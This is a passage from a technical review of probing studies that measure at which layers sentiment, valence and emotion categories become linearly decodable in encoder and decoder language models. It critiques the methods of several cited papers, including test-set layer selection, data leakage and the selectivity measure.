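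Three aspects of the study make very early peaks harder to interpret. Half the runs use a small neural network as the probe, so the percentages do not measure linear decodability alone. The two descriptions of the method differ on whether the profiles include the embedding layer, which matters a good deal when the reported peak is near the lowest layer. And for datasets without a labelled test set, the study split the labelled texts at random. If it did this with SST-2's training items, fragments of one sentence could land on both sides of the split, and recognising familiar words would raise the scores more than it should.

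### Sentence encoders, T5 and a selector without labels

*Reading Between the Layers* also covers contrastive sentence encoders, which are trained to pull the vectors of related texts together and push those of unrelated texts apart. It reports that they peak at a median relative depth of 0.08 under mean pooling, the first layer of a 12-layer model. The median comes from 12 runs of Sentence-T5 and Instructor, both built on T5, an encoder-decoder in which one stack of layers reads the text with full attention and a second generates an answer. T5-v1.1, Flan-T5 and ByT5, which the paper classes by their original task of restoring missing spans of text, have the same median. The early peak therefore probably has more to do with T5 than with contrastive training. Under last-token pooling, the two contrastive models peak at a median depth of 0.83, while the other three still peak early in every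 classification run. None of these T5-based models was tested on SST-2.

The paper's practical proposal is a rule for choosing a layer without any labels, the Stable Geometry Index. It takes a tenth of the texts, computes their vectors at each layer and adds four scores:

$$G_\ell=R_\ell+C_\ell+S_\ell+P_\ell$$

$R$ is higher for layers whose singular values (the spread of the vectors along their main directions) depart from a simple power law. $C$ is higher when the vectors spread over many directions, $S$ when the spread is not too lopsided and has some local variety, and $P$ is slightly higher for layers about 80% of the way up. In 383 tests on the twelve masked-type encoders, the best layer chosen with hindsight beat the final layer by 3.00 points on average, and the layer chosen by the index beat it by 1.20 points, or 40% of that gain. On mean-pooled classification, the index did better,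 gaining 2.48 of about 3.6 possible points. The index may make a full sweep of probes unnecessary, but it cannot locate sentiment, because for a given model, readout and set of texts it selects the same layer whether the labels are polarity, topic or the author's age.

### What fine-tuning on sentiment changes

Everything so far concerns frozen models. In fine-tuning, the model's own weights change to fit the labels, and the resulting curves answer a different question. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, published an early layer-by-layer result of this kind. They attached a classifier to one layer of BERT-base at a time, fine-tuned on IMDb and measured the test error:

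| Layer used (of 12) | Test error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.07% | 88.93% |
| 2 | 9.81% | 90.19% |
| 4 | 8.66% | 91.34% |
| 6 | 6.83% | 93.17% |
| 8 | 6.41% | 93.59% |
| 10 | 5.70% | 94.30% |
| 11 | 5.46% | 94.54% |
| 12 | 5.42% | 94.58% |

(Sun and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 11.)

Unlike the frozen RoBERTa profile, this curve never falls. Each row shows how well a BERT cut off at that layer can learn the task, so an extra layer adds parameters to train. The last step is still negligible, a gain of ten correctly classified reviews out of 25,000.

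Logistic regression on TF-IDF features reached 89.5% accuracy on IMDb in *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (2020), slightly more than one fine-tuned layer of BERT. BERT needs four layers to match the 91.2% of Wang and Manning's best word-pair classifier. If a curve starts at 89% on long reviews, accuracy in the first several layers may therefore be little evidence that the model uses context.

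Fine-tuning seems to affect mainly the upper layers. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) passed each layer's hidden states directly to BERT's output layer to see whether it could recover the input tokens. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the results changed only for the last few layers. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. When only the output layer and the task-specific layer were trained, models kept 64% of their usual quality on average across tasks. Fine-tuning the upper half of the network brought quality close to its usual level. On SST-2, the 24-layer large versions of BERT and RoBERTa improved slightly when 12 to 16 layers stayed frozen.

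This fits the RoBERTa profile well. If the middle layers already make polarity easy to read, fine-tuning can leave them mostly unchanged and retrain the upper layers to preserve the signal. Final accuracy can be high without much change in the lower half. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached 92.8% on the SST-2 validation set in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020), about five points above the best frozen layer of RoBERTa.

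A more dramatic picture comes from Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on tweets and then let clustering algorithms divide the hidden states into two groups without seeing any labels. These are the shares of tweets for which k-means, the simplest of the algorithms, produced a grouping that matched the sentiment:

| Layer | Short tweets | Long tweets |
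|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 50–55% | 52–54% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 54.1% |
| 11 | 78.9% | 54.1% |
| 12 | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The table shows that, after fine-tuning, sentiment becomes the dominant difference between tweets only in the last layers, and for long tweets only in the very last. Sentiment may still be linearly decodable before layer 10. K-means finds the most prominent division among the vectors, which in the lower layers could be length or topic, while a linear probe can find sentiment along a direction that accounts for hardly any of the variance. Xue and colleagues did not run the same clustering on RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so the size of the change is unknown, although the top layer of a model with no sentiment training is unlikely to cluster this way.

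Probe accuracy on a publicly available encoder already fine-tuned for sentiment should therefore peak at or near the final layer. This peak results from training on sentiment labels, so it should not count as evidence of where sentiment is decodable after masked language modelling alone.

### Affect in recent embedding models

Many current systems use models that output a single vector per text, and researchers have begun to test these models for emotional content. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) compared twelve of them without fine-tuning in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*. For words, they predicted graded valence (how pleasant), arousal (how energetic) and dominance (how much in control), as well as the intensity of eight emotions. For Reddit comments, they predicted seven emotion categories, including neutral. None of these targets is sentence polarity,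 though valence is close to it.

In their word-level test, Ciani and colleagues grouped words by meaning and kept each group on one side of the train-test split. This guards against a kind of leakage that also threatens sentiment probes. If "pleasure" is in the training set and "pleasurable" is in the test set, a probe can succeed just because the two vectors are close.

With embeddings from KaLM Embedding v2, the best model on valence, arousal and dominance, a linear regression explained 63.7% of the variance and a small neural network explained 67.7%. The network outperformed the regression for all twelve models, by 3 to 7 points. On the Reddit comments, the linear classifier trailed the network by less than one point of F1 on average, and for KaLM it was ahead (0.588 against 0.565). Most of the accessible information about emotion categories in these output vectors is thus available linearly.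 The best result with frozen embeddings, an F1 of 0.600 from Gemini Embedding and the neural network, is not far below the 0.64 that the dataset's original paper reported for fine-tuned BERT, though that paper did not specify its classification threshold.

Ciani and colleagues used only the final output, so these results do not show how performance varies across layers. A middle layer might do better, as in RoBERTa, or training for embeddings might have made sentiment easiest to decode at the output. The "text encoders" here also include Linq Embed Mistral, LLaMA Embed Nemotron and Qwen3 Embedding, which are all built from decoder-only models, so their scores do not show how well BERT's successors perform.

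## Layer profiles in decoder-only models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression at every layer of nine decoders: Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) and Qwen (five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion). Two of their nine datasets, 6,920 single sentences from film reviews and 2,000 IMDb reviews, concern polarity. They kept a fifth of each for testing. In all nine models, accuracy on both datasets rose over the first layers and levelled off around the middle. Larger models reached higher peaks and tended to level off at a smaller relative depth, though on IMDb this depth did not fall consistently with size in the Qwen and Gemma families.

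Each prompt ends by asking whether the review is positive or negative, so these profiles describe a model that already has the question in its input. The probes read the second normalisation inside each layer, not the residual stream. Accuracy levelled off at a later layer when Jin and colleagues added noise, either by putting a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each sentence or by storing Gemma 2B's weights in 8 bits.

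The exact depths are less reliable than the general shape. With $\alpha_i$ as the accuracy at layer $i$ of $d$, the paper defines the "converging point" as

$$C=\max\left\{\frac{i}{d}\;:\;\left|\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}}-1\right|<0.03\right\}$$

Taken literally, the formula defines the converging point as the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%. If a curve ends flat, that is its final layer. The published converging points are often much earlier, so the code presumably used a different rule, perhaps choosing the first such layer. For the invented six-layer profile from earlier, the formula gives layer 6, while choosing the first such layer gives layer 4.

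### Llama at three sizes

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) give exact layers for polarity. They probed the residual stream of three instruction-tuned Llama models: 3.2 1B (16 layers), 3.2 3B (28 layers) and 3.1 8B (32 layers). Three of their four datasets are film reviews with two labels, and the fourth is Emotion, the tweets with six emotion categories. They used only the full sentences from SST-2, not the phrase fragments, and only short IMDb reviews.

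The six pooling rules are the mean, the last token, the maximum, the minimum, a concatenation of mean, maximum and minimum, and an "attention" mean. The "attention" mean has no learned parameters. It averages each token's coordinates, turns those averages into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the token vectors. The twelve classifiers range from logistic regression and a linear SVM to decision trees and small neural networks, and each gets five rounds of tuning.

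These are the best results for polarity. Di Palma and colleagues count the first transformer layer as 0, so the relative depths in brackets are calculated from the layer number plus one.

| Model | Dataset | Best layer, last token | Accuracy | Best layer, any pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SST-2 | 8 (0.56) | 93.5% | 10 (0.69) | 94.5% |
| 1B | IMDb | 8 (0.56) | 90.1% | 8 (0.56) | 94.0% |
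| 1B | Rotten Tomatoes | 8 (0.56) | 87.9% | 8 (0.56) | 89.4% |
| 3B | SST-2 | 13 (0.50) | 95.2% | 5 (0.21) | 95.9% |
| 3B | IMDb | 13 (0.50) | 91.8% | 4 (0.18) | 95.2% |
| 3B | Rotten Tomatoes | 13 (0.50) | 89.5% | 3 (0.14) | 90.9% |
| 8B | SST-2 | 14 (0.47) | 95.3% | 3 (0.13) | 96.1% |
| 8B | IMDb | 11 (0.38) | 92.7% | 4 (0.16) | 95.8% |
| 8B | Rotten Tomatoes | 14 (0.47) | 91.8% | 9 and 14 (0.31 and 0.47) | 92.0% |

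A linear classifier gave the best result in six of the nine last-token cases and five of the nine with any pooling, so some rows come from nonlinear probes.

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that polarity is most detectable in the middle layers. The last-token results support this well, since all nine peaks fall between 0.38 and 0.56 of the model's depth. The results with any pooling don't support it well, because in the two larger models the highest score on every dataset comes from a layer in the first third, though in one case a middle layer ties with it.

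The paper also lists a runner-up for each dataset, and in five of those six cases it is a middle layer with almost the same score:

| Model and dataset | Early layer | Middle layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SST-2 | layer 5, 95.94% | layer 12, 95.77% | 3 of 1,821 sentences |
| 3B, IMDb | layer 4, 95.23% | layer 14, 95.22% | 1 of 7,000 reviews |
| 8B, SST-2 | layer 3, 96.05% | layer 14, 95.99% | 1 of 1,821 sentences |
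| 8B, IMDb | layer 4, 95.79% | layer 16, 95.76% | 2 of 7,000 reviews |
| 8B, Rotten Tomatoes | layer 9, 92.03% | layer 14, 92.03% | none of 1,066 snippets |

For the 8B model on SST-2, the scores at layers 3 and 14 both come from logistic regression on concatenated vectors, so only the layer differs. Each score has a standard error of about 0.46 points, nearly eight times the gap between them. The two probes differ by one correct sentence, a difference that no paired test could distinguish from chance. The data therefore don't identify a best layer. Accuracy could be flat from layer 3 to layer 14, or it could peak at both layers and dip between them.

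The two columns of the first table fit together if reviews become easy to classify early at the positions of their own words, and the last token takes about half the network to collect the result. The advantage of pooling over the last token is largest on IMDb, at 3 to 4 points, and at most 1.5 points on the other two datasets. This is what we would expect if one position struggles to represent a longer text. (Concatenation also gives the classifier three times as many coordinates.)

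Word counting does not explain the early scores. On Rotten Tomatoes, layer 3 of the 3B model reaches 90.9%, over 11 points above Wang and Manning's best word-pair classifier. The test splits differ, but not enough to account for the gap. Some of the advantage may come from Llama's pretrained word embeddings, but Di Palma and colleagues report no embedding baseline to show how much.

### Layers chosen on the test set

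The paper lists a training set and a test set for each dataset, but no validation set. For SST-2, it lists 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences, leaving out the 872 normally used for validation. The paper then introduces SentriLlama, a classifier that keeps the model up to its best layer and discards the rest. Its reported accuracies match the best test scores from the layer search, to within rounding. In effect, the layer, the pooling rule and the classifier were chosen using the same test set that produced the final score.

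For the 8B model, 32 layers, six pooling rules and twelve classifiers allow up to 2,304 combinations per dataset. By the same reasoning as for choosing among 12 layers, picking the best combination could overestimate its score on SST-2 by up to about 1.6 points. The real bias must be smaller, but is probably still large compared with the differences between the leading layers. The last-token peaks are less prone to this bias because they come from a smaller search and recur at similar depths on three datasets.

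### Emotion categories at the first layer

On the Emotion tweets, the choice of pooling rule moves the peak much further:

| Model | Concatenation: layer | Classifier | Accuracy | Last token: layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | linear SVM | 78.8% | 7 | 68.3% |
| 3B | 1 | small neural network | 82.2% | 4 | 69.4% |
| 8B | 0 | linear SVM | 86.9% | 4 | 68.9% |

After one or two layers, a token's state is still close to its embedding, so these classifiers probably rely on words that name the emotion, which many of the tweets contain. Maximum and minimum pooling can preserve the signal from a single such word, which mean pooling would dilute. A decision-tree ensemble also reached 86.6% on maximum-pooled states at layer 0 of the 8B model. Its trees test whether a coordinate exceeds a threshold, which here is close to testing whether a certain kind of word occurs anywhere in the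 tweet. In the 1B model, the same kind of classifier tied for the best score at layer 10, so the early peak is not the only one in that model.

Larger models do better under concatenation but not with the last token. Extra depth can't explain this at such an early layer. The larger models have longer vectors (12,288 coordinates after concatenation in the 8B model, 6,144 in the 1B), which may simply make more words distinguishable. A TF-IDF baseline and a random projection of equal size would test this, but the paper includes neither.

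The result therefore shows that these labels are easy to decode from early layers, but it gives little reason to locate emotion in general there. On Bollepally and colleagues' descriptions of situations, decoding in the same 3B model peaked at the eleventh of 28 layers.

### Probes against prompts and fine-tuned encoders

Di Palma and colleagues also prompted the Llama models for the label directly. Their abstract reports a gain from probing of up to 14%, but the results table shows a much wider range. On the polarity datasets, the probe beat each model's best prompt by 20 to 25 points for the 1B model, 2 to 4 for the 3B and 1 to 3 for the 8B. On Emotion, the margin was 31 to 44 points.

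The probe was trained on thousands of labelled texts, while the prompts contained at most six examples, so the probe's gains over prompting do not measure what the model fails to express. One prompt also told the model to reason step by step but output only the label, which prevented it from writing out its reasoning. With that prompt, the 1B model scored 49.9% to 50.0% on the polarity datasets, the same as guessing.

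The comparison with encoders has a different problem:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, frozen, best probe | 96.1% | 95.8% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 95.3% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 84.2% |

The encoders' scores come only from their final output after fine-tuning. Nobody fitted probes to their intermediate layers here, so the table doesn't show which layer of RoBERTa makes sentiment easiest to decode. RoBERTa-large's 90.4% on SST-2 is also below the 92.8% that the much smaller BERT-base reached on the validation set after fine-tuning, in the semantic class probing work described earlier, so a better training run might change the ranking.

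The sizes listed for the shortened Llama models may also be unreliable. An 8B model cut after layer 3 has about 1.4 billion parameters, which fits the measured memory use of 3.2 gigabytes. But the paper lists 3.5 billion parameters for SST-2, which fits a cut near the middle. The row therefore seems to combine the accuracy of an early layer with the size of a model cut near the middle.

### The wording of the prompt moves the profile

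Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, set out to explain why Di Palma and colleagues had found emotions in early layers while Tak and colleagues (2025) had found them in intermediate ones. They reused Di Palma's split of the Emotion tweets and fitted a logistic regression to the last token at every layer, with several prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

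| Text before the tweet | Highest accuracy | Layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57% | 3 to 7 | 54% |
| a one-sentence question about the emotion | 81% | 25 to 27 | 79% |
| a longer request to infer the emotion | 58% | 5 to 9 | 56% |
| a question and two solved examples | 78% | 24 to 26 | 75% |

(The last prompt also adds "Answer:" after the tweet.)

The one-sentence question raises the peak by 24 points and moves it from the first quarter of the network to the last. The question comes before the tweet, so the probe reads the state at the tweet's last token in both cases. Maheswaran and Desarkar argue that the later layers maintain and strengthen emotion information when the model's next task is to name the emotion, and that otherwise information more useful for predicting the next token can replace it.

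The third row doesn't fit this account. The longer request also asks for the emotion and comes before the tweet, yet its profile is almost the same as with no instruction. The 1B model shows the same pattern, with peaks of 56%, 82% and 57% for the first three rows. Maheswaran and Desarkar included this prompt to check whether length explained the benefit of solved examples, and the result rules that out. It also shows that asking for the emotion is not enough to produce a late peak. Something about the wording matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

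The prompt also does not explain Di Palma and colleagues' very early peaks at layers 0 and 1, which came from concatenation, whereas Maheswaran and Desarkar used only the last token. Without an instruction, the two studies' results for the 8B model are similar in depth (layer 4 against layers 3 to 7) but differ in accuracy (69% against 57%). Di Palma and colleagues tuned their classifier, while Maheswaran and Desarkar used a fixed penalty, which may account for part of the difference in accuracy.

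Maheswaran and Desarkar also extracted a direction for each emotion without fitting a classifier. They paired texts that express the emotion with texts that express another, subtracted the last-token states within each pair, and took the first principal component of up to 200 differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. They then counted how often the text with the emotion lay further along this direction than its partner. Random guessing would score 50%.

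In Llama 8B, most of these directions worked best in layers 20 to 31. The accuracies within one dataset are probably too high because the test pairs were reshuffled training texts, so transfer between datasets is a better test. A happiness direction extracted from stories written by a language model ranked 97% of pairs correctly on people's descriptions of events in their own lives, compared with 96% for a direction extracted from those descriptions. On the tweets, the story-based direction reached 75.5%. The best layer was chosen using the same pairs as the final score, so the exact peak layers should be treated with the same caution as Di Palma's.

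### Valence in Apertus and Gemma 4

A different extraction method gives opposite depth profiles in two recent models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers), both instruction-tuned. Their label is the graded valence of emotion words. At each layer they proceeded as follows:

1. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, which gave two collections of 1,539 stories.
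2. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens and stories for each emotion.
3. From 40 neutral stories, they found the main directions of variation, enough to cover half the variance, and removed these from the emotion averages.
4. They computed the first principal component of the 171 resulting vectors and correlated the emotions' positions along it with human valence ratings.

In Apertus, the correlation stayed near zero through the first half of the network, reached 0.17 at layer 18 and passed 0.60 at layer 21. It peaked at 0.72 in layer 23 on Apertus's own stories and at 0.76 in layer 31 on Gemma's. In Gemma, the correlation peaked at 0.79 in layer 13 on Apertus's stories and at 0.83 in layer 16 on its own. On Apertus's stories, it then fell close to zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 near the output. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported a correlation of 0.81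 at a mid-to-late layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Valence may still be linearly decodable in the upper half of Gemma. The first principal component is the direction along which the emotions differ most, whether or not that difference is valence. If another difference becomes larger at layer 18, valence can move to the second or third component, where a probe can still decode it. Xue and colleagues' clustering of RoBERTa's states had the same limitation.

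Van der Ben and colleagues infer from their similarity analysis that valence information survives the collapse in Gemma. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two layers arrange the emotions in the same way up to rotation and overall scale. In Gemma, the value was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers, including pairs on either side of the collapse. In Apertus, however, the arrangement changed substantially between layers 12 and 21, at about the depth where the correlation rose.

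A ridge regression that predicts valence for held-out emotions would be a more direct test. It would also show whether Apertus lacks decodable valence before layer 18. That seems unlikely, given how early the polarity of reviews can be decoded from Llama's states. The two models differ in architecture, training data and later tuning, so even a confirmed difference in depth would have no obvious cause.

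The correlation between the second component and arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma on stories written by Gemma, but only 0.17 and 0.21, respectively, on stories written by Apertus. A profile based on one model's stories may therefore reflect the content of those particular stories.

### Plateaus, late declines and model size

The descriptions of events in the study by Maheswaran and Desarkar allow a comparison of three Llama sizes under the same conditions. The labels are six emotion categories, with equal numbers of each, and the probe reads the last token:

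| Model | No instruction: peak | Lowest later score | Final layer | With question: peak | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 71% (layers 6 and 8) | 64% | 69% | 79% (layers 14 and 15) | 79% |
| 3B | 71% (layers 7 and 8) | 65% | 69% | 79% (layers 16 and 17) | 76% |
| 8B | 73% (layers 16 and 18) | 70% | 72% | 81% (from layer 15) | 81% |

With 660 test texts, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so model size has little effect on the peak, but it does seem to affect the layers after it. Without an instruction, the two smaller models lose 6 or 7 points in their upper layers and recover most of that by the end, while the 8B model stays nearly flat. With the question, the 8B model reaches its plateau at layer 15, halfway up, and stays there through the output.

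The best evidence that polarity becomes harder to decode in late layers is the comparison by Odonnat and colleagues, where sentiment was usually easier to decode at 60% of the depth than at the final layer. The benchmark's plain classification format suggests that its texts came without a fixed question whose answer was the sentiment, so the result may not carry over to prompts like those of Jin and colleagues.

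Jin and colleagues' finding that larger models level off earlier may simply reflect their greater number of layers. On the event descriptions without an instruction, accuracy first reaches 70% after seven layers in the 1B model, eight in the 3B and nine in the 8B (layers 6, 7 and 8, counting from zero). The relative depth falls from 0.44 to 0.29 and 0.28 mainly because the larger models have more layers above that point. Di Palma's last-token peaks on SST-2 also move to a smaller relative depth, from 0.56 to 0.50 and 0.47, although the number of layers below them rises from 9 to 14 and 15. A claim that sentiment appears "earlier" in larger models should therefore specify whether it refers to relative depth or number of layers.

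On one dataset of labelled dialogues, the 8B model reaches 100% test accuracy from layer 16 on without an instruction, while the 1B and 3B models peak at 71% and 75%. A leak between training and test data is the more likely reason for this gap, because perfect agreement with human emotion labels on 463 dialogues would be remarkable for any model. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest instead that following two speakers takes more parameters.

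The evidence on instruction tuning is thin, because nearly all these decoders are instruction-tuned. Di Palma and colleagues include one base model, Llama 3.2 1B before that tuning:

| Llama 3.2 1B | SST-2 | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 93.1% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | 94.5% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.8% |

Neither version is consistently better. The paper doesn't list the base model's best layers, but they can be worked out from the parameter counts it reports. The model has about 263 million parameters in its embeddings and 61 million in each layer, so the listed 810 million corresponds to nine layers and 384 million to two. Numbering from 0, the base model's best layer is therefore layer 8 on all three polarity datasets and layer 1 on Emotion. The tuned model has the same best layers except on SST-2, where its best is layer 10.

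## Comparing encoders and decoders on the same measure

On SST-2, the linear decodability of sentiment peaks at a relative depth of 0.58 in RoBERTa-base with mean pooling and at 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B with the last token. The two results differ in readout, probe and model size, any of which could explain the gap. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, removed some of these differences by fitting the same probe to the same words in five encoders and five decoders. But their labels describe single words, and the closest one to sentiment is graded valence.

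| Family | Models | Parameters | Layers | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, DeBERTa-v3 Large, BGE-M3, Jina-v3 | 0.3 to 0.6 billion | 24 | 1,024 |
| Decoder-only | Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-24B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B | 14 to 32 billion | 24 to 64 | 2,880 to 5,376 |

The labels are 58 properties of English words, such as how often a word occurs, how concrete it is, and how quickly people recognise it. Valence, arousal and dominance each appear twice, from two separate sets of human ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways:

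- The isolated method gives the model the word alone.
- The template method puts it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- The averaged method takes the mean of the word's vectors in 50 sentences from a web corpus.

For every property, model, layer and method, they drew 4,000 words from a set of 9,966, fitted a ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation, and repeated this ten times. The raw score is $R^2$, the share of variance the probe predicts in the values of unseen words. Their main measure is selectivity, here $R^2$ on the real values minus $R^2$ on shuffled ones. They summarise each layer profile by its centre of mass.

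### Valence comes later than word frequency

In both families, frequency has an early centre of mass, while valence, the other affective properties and sensory experience come later. The appendix shows valence only as heatmaps, without printed depths, but it appears to list the 58 properties in order of their average depth across the ten models. These are the places of the two valence ratings in that order:

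| Method | Valence, 1-to-9 ratings | Valence, NRC lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 43rd | 44th |
| Template | 50th | 55th |
| Averaged | 46th | 51st |

Counts of a word's occurrences, or of the documents that contain it, take the top 14 places with the isolated and averaged methods, and 14 of the top 15 with the template.

Valence may still be easy to read in the early layers of a model that comes late in this list. Slack and colleagues could read a word's own sentiment best at layers 0 and 1 of BERT-base. With the template and averaged methods, selectivity also stays at 80% to 90% of its peak through much of the network.

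The order of the properties is more alike within a family than between families. Tikhomirova and Wulff correlated the ranks of the 58 centres of mass for every pair of models. With the averaged method, the mean of their published correlations is 0.81 between two encoders, 0.75 between two decoders, and 0.55 between an encoder and a decoder. With the template, the last figure drops to 0.39. (Their text puts every pair above 0.30 with the averaged method, but the printed matrix has 0.23 for DeBERTa with Mistral and 0.24 for DeBERTa with Qwen3.)

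The encoders agree partly because two of them, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, started from the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa. Their correlation is 0.99, so for most purposes the study covers four encoders rather than five.

### Shuffled labels can move the peak

The clearest contrast between the families is near the output. Tikhomirova and Wulff counted how often the best layer for a property lies in the last fifth of the network:

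| Family | By selectivity | By raw $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 7.41% | 29.66% |
| Decoders | 0.86% | 0.52% |

The percentages are consistent with 580 profiles per family, from five models, 58 properties and the two methods that supply context. On that total, the best layer would be in the last fifth of the network for 43 encoder profiles by selectivity and 172 by raw fit, against 5 and 3 decoder profiles. If best layers were spread evenly, about 20% would be in the last fifth. Encoders are well above that share by raw fit and well below it by selectivity, while decoders rarely have their best layer near the output on either measure.

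The cause is the shuffled-label score. For whole texts with two labels, subtracting the control accuracy doesn't change the order of the layers, but $R^2$ behaves differently because it can fall below zero. A probe fitted to shuffled values still makes varied predictions for new words, but they have nothing to do with the values it should predict. Its squared error is then the variance of the values plus the variance of the predictions, which gives

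$$R^2_{\text{rand}}\approx 1-\frac{\text{Var}(y)+\text{Var}(\hat y)}{\text{Var}(y)}=-\frac{\text{Var}(\hat y)}{\text{Var}(y)}=-v_\ell$$

Here $v_\ell$ measures how much noise the probe picks up at layer $\ell$. In this study the shuffled score ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Subtracting a negative number adds to the score:

$$\text{selectivity}_\ell=R^2_\ell+v_\ell$$

The measure therefore adds a bonus to a layer's score when the probe overfits. An early layer $a$ scores higher than a late layer $b$ whenever $b$'s lead in raw fit is smaller than the difference between their bonuses, $v_a-v_b$.

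Tikhomirova and Wulff give both measures at the first and last layers, averaged over all 58 properties, so the bonus follows by subtraction. These are the values for the averaged method:

| Model | Raw $R^2$, first → last | Bonus $v$, first → last | Selectivity, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
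| DeBERTa-v3 Large | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Jina-v3 | 0.32 → 0.46 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.48 → 0.51 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.63 |

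In DeBERTa, raw fit is 0.05 higher at the last layer than at the first, but the first layer's bonus is 0.09 larger, so the first layer's selectivity is 0.04 higher. From the first layer to the last, the bonus shrinks by 0.05 to 0.09 in the encoders but only by 0.01 to 0.04 in the decoders. Using selectivity therefore shifts peaks away from the output much more strongly in the encoders, which probably accounts for most of the fall from 29.66% to 7.41%.

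Some correction can be justified, because overfitting also lowers the real probe's score. But a regression fits noise roughly in proportion to the variance it can't explain. For the real values, that is about half of the total variance, so selectivity adds back around twice what the layer lost. If it added back half as much, DeBERTa's first and last layers would score almost the same.

The bonus also depends on the penalty. The best strategy on shuffled values is to predict the mean every time, which requires a very large penalty. Tikhomirova and Wulff tuned the penalty only between 1,000 and 10,000. With a wider range, the shuffled score would approach zero and selectivity would approach the raw fit.

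The order of the properties is more reliable than their depths. Shuffling removes nearly everything that distinguishes valence from frequency, so both get about the same bonus at a given layer. However, that bonus can still shift a flat profile further than a steep one.

### The space before an isolated word

Adding context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and all 58 properties benefited. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that these properties rely on contextual processing to become linearly accessible. Their own figures suggest a duller explanation for much of the gain. These are the advantages of the averaged method over the isolated one, in selectivity:

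| Models | At the first layer | At the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DeBERTa, BGE-M3, Jina-v3 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| The five decoders | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.19 |

Context has had little chance to act by the first layer, and in four encoders it makes almost no difference there. RoBERTa, however, behaves like the decoders. What it shares with them is a tokenizer that treats "happy" after a space and "happy" at the very start of a text as different tokens. The second form is rarer, and the tokenizer is more likely to cut it into pieces. An isolated word without a leading space would therefore start from a worse embedding in exactly these six models. (In decoders, the oversized vector at the first position may do further damage.)

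If that is right, decodability peaks later for isolated words partly because the network first has to recover from an unusual input. The problem affects every decoder but only one encoder, so a comparison based on isolated words could attribute a tokenizer effect to architecture. Adding a space before each word would be an easy way to test this.

### Size, and words against sentences

The smallest decoder in the study has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest encoder, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The decoders are also newer and were trained on far more text, and several were instruction-tuned, while the encoders BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 were trained further as embedding models. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate architecture from training.

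The encoders' and decoders' vectors also differ in their number of coordinates. Each probe was trained on 3,200 words at a time, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in four of the decoders but about three times the number in the encoders. This difference makes the decoders' higher scores at their best layers hard to interpret.

The number of layers is less of a concern because GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, like the encoders, and its order of properties still correlates better with the other decoders (0.58 to 0.70) than with the encoders (0.47 to 0.53).

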